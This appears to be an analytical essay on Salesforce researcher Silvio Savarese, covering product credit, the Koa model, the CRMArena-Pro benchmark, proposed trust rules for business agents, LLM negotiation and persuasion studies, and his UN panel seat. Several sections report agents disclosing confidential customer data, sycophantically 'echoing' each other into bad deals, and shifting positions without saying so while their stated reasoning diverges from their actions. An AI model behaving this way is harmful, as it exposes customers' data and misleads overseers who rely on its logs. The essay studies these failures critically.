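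In 2024 Salesforce released a benchmark to help companies choose a language model for customer relationship management (CRM), the work that its software supports. Savarese argued that the benchmark could lead a business to choose a smaller, more specialised model with a smaller carbon footprint. The comparison was useful to Salesforce's customers, who could already choose among outside models, their own and Salesforce's. But Salesforce was setting the test while also selling its own models.

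### Who built Einstein GPT and Agentforce?

Some accounts give Savarese and the research group too much credit for two Salesforce products. TIME's *Silvio Savarese* (2024) describes Savarese as the leader of Einstein GPT, the generative AI product that Salesforce introduced in March 2023. Some online biographies also credit him and the research group with developing Agentforce, the platform for building AI agents that followed in autumn 2024.

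In May 2023, Salesforce announced that Shih, who had been running its customer service software, would move to the new job of CEO of Salesforce AI. It also created an organisation under her to advance AI products across the company. Shih still held the job when TIME published its entry on 5 September 2024. *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents* (Goldman, 2024), published the same day, describes in detail how Agentforce came about but doesn't mention Savarese. Salesforce lacked a good, easy tool for building agents, so in 2023 it bought the startup Airkit, whose co-founder, Adam Evans, became head of product for Salesforce's AI platform.

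A news article can easily leave out researchers, so Goldman's omission proves little by itself. Salesforce's biography of Savarese is better evidence, since the company has a strong incentive to list their achievements. The biography calls Savarese the architect of an incubation programme called AI Foundry and of Enterprise General Intelligence, the group's name for its goal of business AI that is both capable and consistent. It doesn't credit them with Einstein GPT or Agentforce.

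The research group supplied some of the foundations for Salesforce's generative AI products. Shih said that it had worked on language models for several years and had pioneered prompt engineering, the craft of wording a model's instructions, in 2018. Socher led the group during that work, so Savarese inherited a team with experience in language. Goldman reports that CodeGen then helped Salesforce release generative AI products quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Goldman dates CodeGen to 2021, which is a little early for the finished models, because the team only collected the Python code for the last stage of training that October. Savarese's group is best described as developing models and methods, which Shih, Evans and their teams used along with other technology to build products.

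### Koa and the current research

The group has a stronger claim to Koa, a model for CRM work that Salesforce announced on 15 September 2026. LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026) reports that Salesforce AI Research trained the model with help from Nvidia. Rohan Kumar, the company's platform and engineering chief, presented it, so the division of labour seems much the same as before. Savarese's own role in the work is unclear.

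The team didn't build Koa from nothing. As Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*, explains, they started with Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, and trained it further on simulated business tasks from 14 industries. The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The second was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. In the standard version, attempt $i$ gets the value

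$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose the model tries four times to send a customer's complaint to the right department and succeeds once, scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets a value of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the steps in the first attempt more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard.

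In Salesforce's tests, Koa matched or beat several leading general-purpose models on CRM tasks and made about a third as many errors. Kumar said the company used no customer data in training. Wheatley's article is confusing on this point because it also says the simulated tasks were made from Salesforce's "customer data", but in the same sentence traces them to the company's experience of installing CRM systems.

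The group's current research is mostly about agents. Salesforce (2026) lists nine papers for the main programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in December. Shafiq Joty, who also worked with Savarese on the bargaining study, co-wrote four of them. In one, Prathyusha Jwalapuram, Joty and others found that systems which automatically design a team of agents could cost up to ten times as much to run as a single agent, without doing better. That result is awkward for a company that sells agents, and it is a good sign that the group can publish it. Another paper describes a way to estimate how well a model will do on expensive agent tests from just 100 ordinary questions, at about a hundredth of the cost.

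Savarese isn't an author of any of the nine papers, which is normal for the head of a large research group. The papers are therefore better evidence of what the group can do than of his own research. Other researchers are presenting Cerebro, a language model that helps business agents use software tools, at a workshop.

### The TIME list and the Sea board

The entry that overstated Savarese's role in Einstein GPT was part of TIME's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It ends with a disclosure that Marc Benioff, TIME's co-chair and owner, is the CEO of Salesforce. TIME didn't say whether Benioff had any part in the choice. The entry is also almost entirely about Salesforce's products and doesn't mention Savarese's two decades of computer vision research, so the listing is weak evidence of his standing among scientists.

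Savarese has also been a director of Sea, a Singapore company that runs the online marketplace Shopee, since August 2024. According to Sea's profile *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, Savarese's job at Salesforce includes leading research and various AI-related investments.

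## What does Savarese say makes AI agents trustworthy, and what does the evidence show?

In most of his public remarks about AI agents, Savarese stresses consistency. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as looking up records or sending messages, to finish a task. The research group's goal, Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI), combines capability and consistency. At a press conference covered by VentureBeat, Savarese said that language models can do well on standardized tests and write sophisticated poetry, but often stumble when a business needs the same task done reliably.

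An agent can be capable without being consistent. If an agent handled 90% of refunds correctly, that would be a respectable benchmark score, but a customer who asked for ten refunds would have a 65% chance of encountering at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Savarese and Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's chief legal officer, call this variation the "wriggling problem" in their 2026 *Fortune* article, *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn't solved yet*. An agent that runs the same negotiation twice may reach two different deals, so an auditor can't rely on the usual software check that the same input always gives the same output. Savarese wants new evaluation methods before agents handle important deals. He and Niles accept that people vary too, and they propose judging agents as we judge human professionals, by their record over thousands of dealings.

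### Practice in a simulated company

Savarese wants agents to practise in simulated companies before they work with customers. Salesforce has built eVerse, a simulation environment for both voice and text, for this purpose. With the hospital system UCSF Health, Salesforce is training agents on thousands of invented scenarios, including unusual ones, before they deal with patients. The plan is plausible, but Savarese and Niles give no results to show that practice reduces mistakes.

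*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Savarese co-wrote, offers firmer evidence. The researchers created two fictional companies inside real Salesforce software, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the data, 29,101 records for the first company and 54,569 for the second. They then asked experienced users of such software to try a few tasks and judge how realistic the companies were. About two-thirds rated the first company realistic or highly realistic, and 62% said the same of the second.

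The benchmark has 19 kinds of task, with 100 questions of each kind per company. An agent might have to send a support case to the right queue, or spot an invalid combination of products in a price quote. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays a user who reveals the details bit by bit, so the agent must ask for the rest.

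Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of single-turn tasks and 35% of multi-turn tasks. They did best at following set procedures, where the strongest had success rates above 83%. The drop on multi-turn tasks matters most for a real business, because customers seldom give all the necessary information in their first message. Some of the drop may come from the simulated users, though, which are also language models and can be unhelpful in ways people aren't.

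Huang and colleagues score agents on finishing tasks and protecting confidential data. Neither score measures whether an agent behaves consistently, which is the half of EGI that is supposed to distinguish it.

The confidentiality test has 480 further questions that the agents should refuse to answer. Some ask for another customer's phone number or order details, some for internal sales figures, and some for company secrets such as unpublished pricing strategies. Without special instructions, the agents almost never refused. An agent is supposed to answer many of the questions about internal figures when staff ask them, so it has to consider who is asking as well as what they want.

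In Salesforce's 2022 interview, Savarese also said that ethical principles belong in the design of an AI system from the start and shouldn't be added later. When Huang and colleagues added confidentiality instructions to the prompt, the agents refused more often but in many cases did worse at their ordinary tasks. This is what one would expect if Savarese is right, but the study didn't include a model designed for confidentiality from the start, so it can't show that such a model would lose less performance.

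All these scores date from May 2025, and the models tested included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models have improved so much since then that 58% and 35% are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

CRMArena-Pro gives agents only two tools, both for searching one company's records. *MCP-Universe*, another 2025 benchmark, covers a wider range of software. It tests language models on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An article listed on Savarese's profile presents MCP-Universe as a framework for building and testing agents.

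### Rules for dealing with other companies' agents

Savarese thinks an AI agent's job is harder when it deals with another company's agent than when it only has a customer to please, because developers have trained both agents to be agreeable. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* illustrates this with a customer's agent that tries to return a pair of shoes. The shop's agent mentions a 15% restocking fee, and the customer's agent calls it reasonable and suggests charging more. Twenty minutes later, both agree that the customer should keep the shoes and pay 25%. The research group calls this "echoing" and reports seeing it in tests, but the article doesn't say how often it happens.

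Savarese and Niles compare the situation to London in 1832, when clerks from 31 rival banks met every afternoon to settle what they owed each other. A bank that broke the rules lost access to the system, and every bank needed access. Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture*, which adapts the *Fortune* article, draws five requirements from the comparison:

1. Agents need standards as well as rules. "Do not disclose customer data" is a rule, but when to concede in a negotiation is a matter of judgment.
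2. Each agent needs an identity that others can verify, and a reputation that builds up over thousands of dealings.
3. Companies should set boundaries for an agent and leave it free to act within them, since nobody can write a script for every case.
4. A named human must be accountable for what an agent agrees to, and the records must show how it reached the decision and what alternatives it considered.
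5. An agent must know when to stop and ask a person, with a lower threshold for decisions that have larger consequences.

One part of this already exists in a simple form as Agent Cards, which are standard descriptions of what an agent can do and what it may commit its owner to. Salesforce says its researchers pioneered them and that Google adopted the idea in its own specification for communication between agents.

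The five requirements are sensible, but the case for them is mostly analogy. The only research in the article is a study of 78,000 agents on a social network with no human members, where 65% of comments added nothing to the post they answered. That setting is very different from two companies settling a contract. The second requirement also suits established firms, which include Salesforce and many of its customers. According to the article, an agent's credibility comes from the company behind it, which gives organisations with a good record an advantage over newcomers with better technology.

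### When agents negotiate

In the December 2026 article on agents that bargain, Venkit and colleagues summarise three sets of experiments. Savarese co-wrote the original paper on one of them, about buying a car. In it, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had a buyer agent and a seller agent settle ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights $\theta_i$ saying how much it cared about each term, so a deal with features $\phi(x)$ was worth

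$$U_i(x) = \theta_i^\top \phi(x)$$

The researchers converted this into a score between 0, the value of walking away, and 1, the agent's ideal deal:

$$\tilde{U}_i = \frac{U_i - d_i}{\max U_i - d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the walk-away value. For example, a seller scores 0.5 if walking away is worth −0.1 to them, the best deal is worth 0.7 and the actual deal is worth 0.3. In some runs, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. There were 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

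| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Good negotiators who know what the other side wants concede on issues that matter little to themselves and ask for something in return. The agents knew enough to do this, since informed buyers could describe the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks. But informing the seller mainly helped the buyer. Informed sellers gave up their preferred model or interior and got almost nothing back on price, a difference of less than $1,000 on average. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

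Venkit and colleagues claim more than their data support when they write that informed sellers did worse and that failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude only that sellers did not benefit. The rise in failed deals is even less certain. In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues used what looks like the same set-up, with neither side informed, and only 5% of deals failed. That is 8 points below the 13% in the first experiment, a difference almost as large as the 9-point rise.

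Any failed deal is a bad sign, however, because almost any deal was better than none for both sides. The researchers had set each agent's walk-away value at its worst permitted deal. They also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. With this step, failed deals among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

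The experiment only partly supports the idea that both agents are too polite. Sellers did move toward what they thought the buyer wanted, but buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. An accommodating agent negotiating with a firm one is a different problem from echoing, and a company would notice it in its profit margin rather than in an absurd conversation. The main results come from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, and both models are now old.

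### When agents persuade

The largest of the three studies, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), describes 4,400 simulations of persuasion in networks of 18 to 42 agents. The connections between agents were copied from who follows whom on Twitter. One agent argued for a policy statement over ten rounds, and in half the runs a second agent argued against it. The other agents could post, comment, like or repost.

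After each round, the researchers gave every agent a seven-point question about the statement. Instead of taking a single answer, they used the probability $p_k$ the model gave to each option $k$:

$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

An agent split evenly between the fourth and fifth options scores 0.58, just on the "agree" side of neutral. This scoring method detects shifts too small to change the agent's answer.

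Of the GPT-4o agents that faced one persuader, 53% moved toward the persuader's side and ended there. With two persuaders, 58% started neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. Agents said they had changed their minds in only 0.18% of their messages. Another 12% of messages softened an earlier position, a figure that Venkit and colleagues leave out.

Venkit and colleagues report that a single persuader shifted entire networks, but in the most densely connected network only 22% to 52% of agents moved toward a lone persuader. They also report that converted agents passed the argument on. The agents did so, but there is little evidence that this persuaded anyone. In runs with one persuader, relayed messages and messages from the persuader both had almost no measurable effect, so the method may be too weak to distinguish their effects.

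Venkit and colleagues also write that adding an opponent led to polarization instead of balance. Individual agents shifted, but their average position ended much closer to the model's answer without persuasion. That sounds like some protection for a company worried about one manipulative outsider.

In the third study, *MMPersuade*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how easily persuasive images and text sway models that can read both. Venkit and colleagues, who describe 450 scenarios and six models, report that product photos and similar images made a sales pitch about 17% more effective. Describing a misleading picture in words made models more cautious, but showing them the picture made them easier to sway, so a company that tests its agents only on text would miss this effect.

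These experiments complicate the fourth requirement, a record of how each agent reached its decision. An agent can change its position without saying so. The persuaders wrote a plan before each post, but only 73% of the techniques they planned appeared in the posts. In the car negotiations, the agents' written reasoning was often right about the other side but had little influence on their offers. A log of an agent's stated reasons is therefore a poor substitute for a log of what it saw and did, which the persuasion researchers recommend keeping.

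The persuasion study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, none of which was a frontier model by December 2026. The agents had no outside tools, and the researchers didn't compare them with people.

### Who sets the test

Salesforce is setting a test for a market in which it sells, as it did with its 2024 benchmark for CRM models. This time its researchers also define what makes an agent trustworthy, so they could choose a definition that the company's products meet.

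However, a company that wanted flattering numbers wouldn't publish the results Salesforce has. CRMArena-Pro shows agents failing most multi-turn tasks and revealing confidential data, and the negotiation paper shows sellers making concessions and getting nothing in return.

That reply is only half convincing, because the models that failed were mainly from other companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their failures give businesses a reason to buy something to put around the model, which Salesforce also sells. Savarese and Niles advise readers to work with organisations that are already solving the problem, and Niles adds that Salesforce is built to help. Huang and colleagues also released CRMArena-Pro's data and code, which counts for more because outsiders can run the tests on any model, including one from Salesforce.

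### Superintelligence and regulation

Savarese has mostly set superintelligence aside. At the press conference about EGI, they said that businesses aren't waiting for the "distant, illusory future" of machines that surpass human intelligence. Given how far AI has come by late 2026, "illusory" is hard to defend. Salesforce has since adopted "superintelligence" in its branding. In *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push*, Stan (2026) reports that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, renamed a platform in October to match Donald Trump's preferred label, "super intelligence". The new name doesn't show that Savarese has changed their mind.

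Savarese and Niles write that the legal framework for negotiating agents doesn't exist yet, but they don't propose a law. Their model is the London clearing house, which worked through reputation and expulsion without a legal mandate. They tell companies that those who help write the standards will have an advantage over those who only comply. Their approach leans toward industry standards, though they also expect regulators to be involved.

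The *Fortune* article and the two Salesforce articles on agents don't discuss catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI. The closest they come is Niles's remark that many agents together can produce outcomes nobody designed. The articles are for business readers, so the omission is weak evidence of what Savarese thinks about such risk.

### The United Nations panel

Savarese is now also a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel's job, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, is to write an annual report on what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, leaving out military uses. It presents the report to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also publish briefs on particular topics, but it can't make or enforce rules.

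More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The criteria included expertise, a balance of regions and sexes, and places for developing countries. IISD reported that Secretary-General António Guterres announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

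The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, which can go through without one. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN shouldn't try to regulate or stifle technologies that decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the second complaint is about where its reports might lead. Neither complaint concerned Savarese, though Ukraine objected to another member, the Russian expert, over ties to a state-owned bank.

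Savarese's term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Savarese under Italy. The United States has two other members, the limit for any nationality. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, so Savarese represents neither Italy nor Salesforce.

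Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. For Savarese, that would cover his Salesforce job and his seat on Sea's board. Other members also have industry jobs, at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UN's published summary of the rules doesn't specify whether the public can see the declarations, or whether a member must step aside when the panel assesses something their employer sells, such as business agents. When the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

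On 3 March 2026, the panel elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It was due to present its first annual report in Geneva on 6–7 July, but it is unclear whether it met that date or what Savarese contributed.
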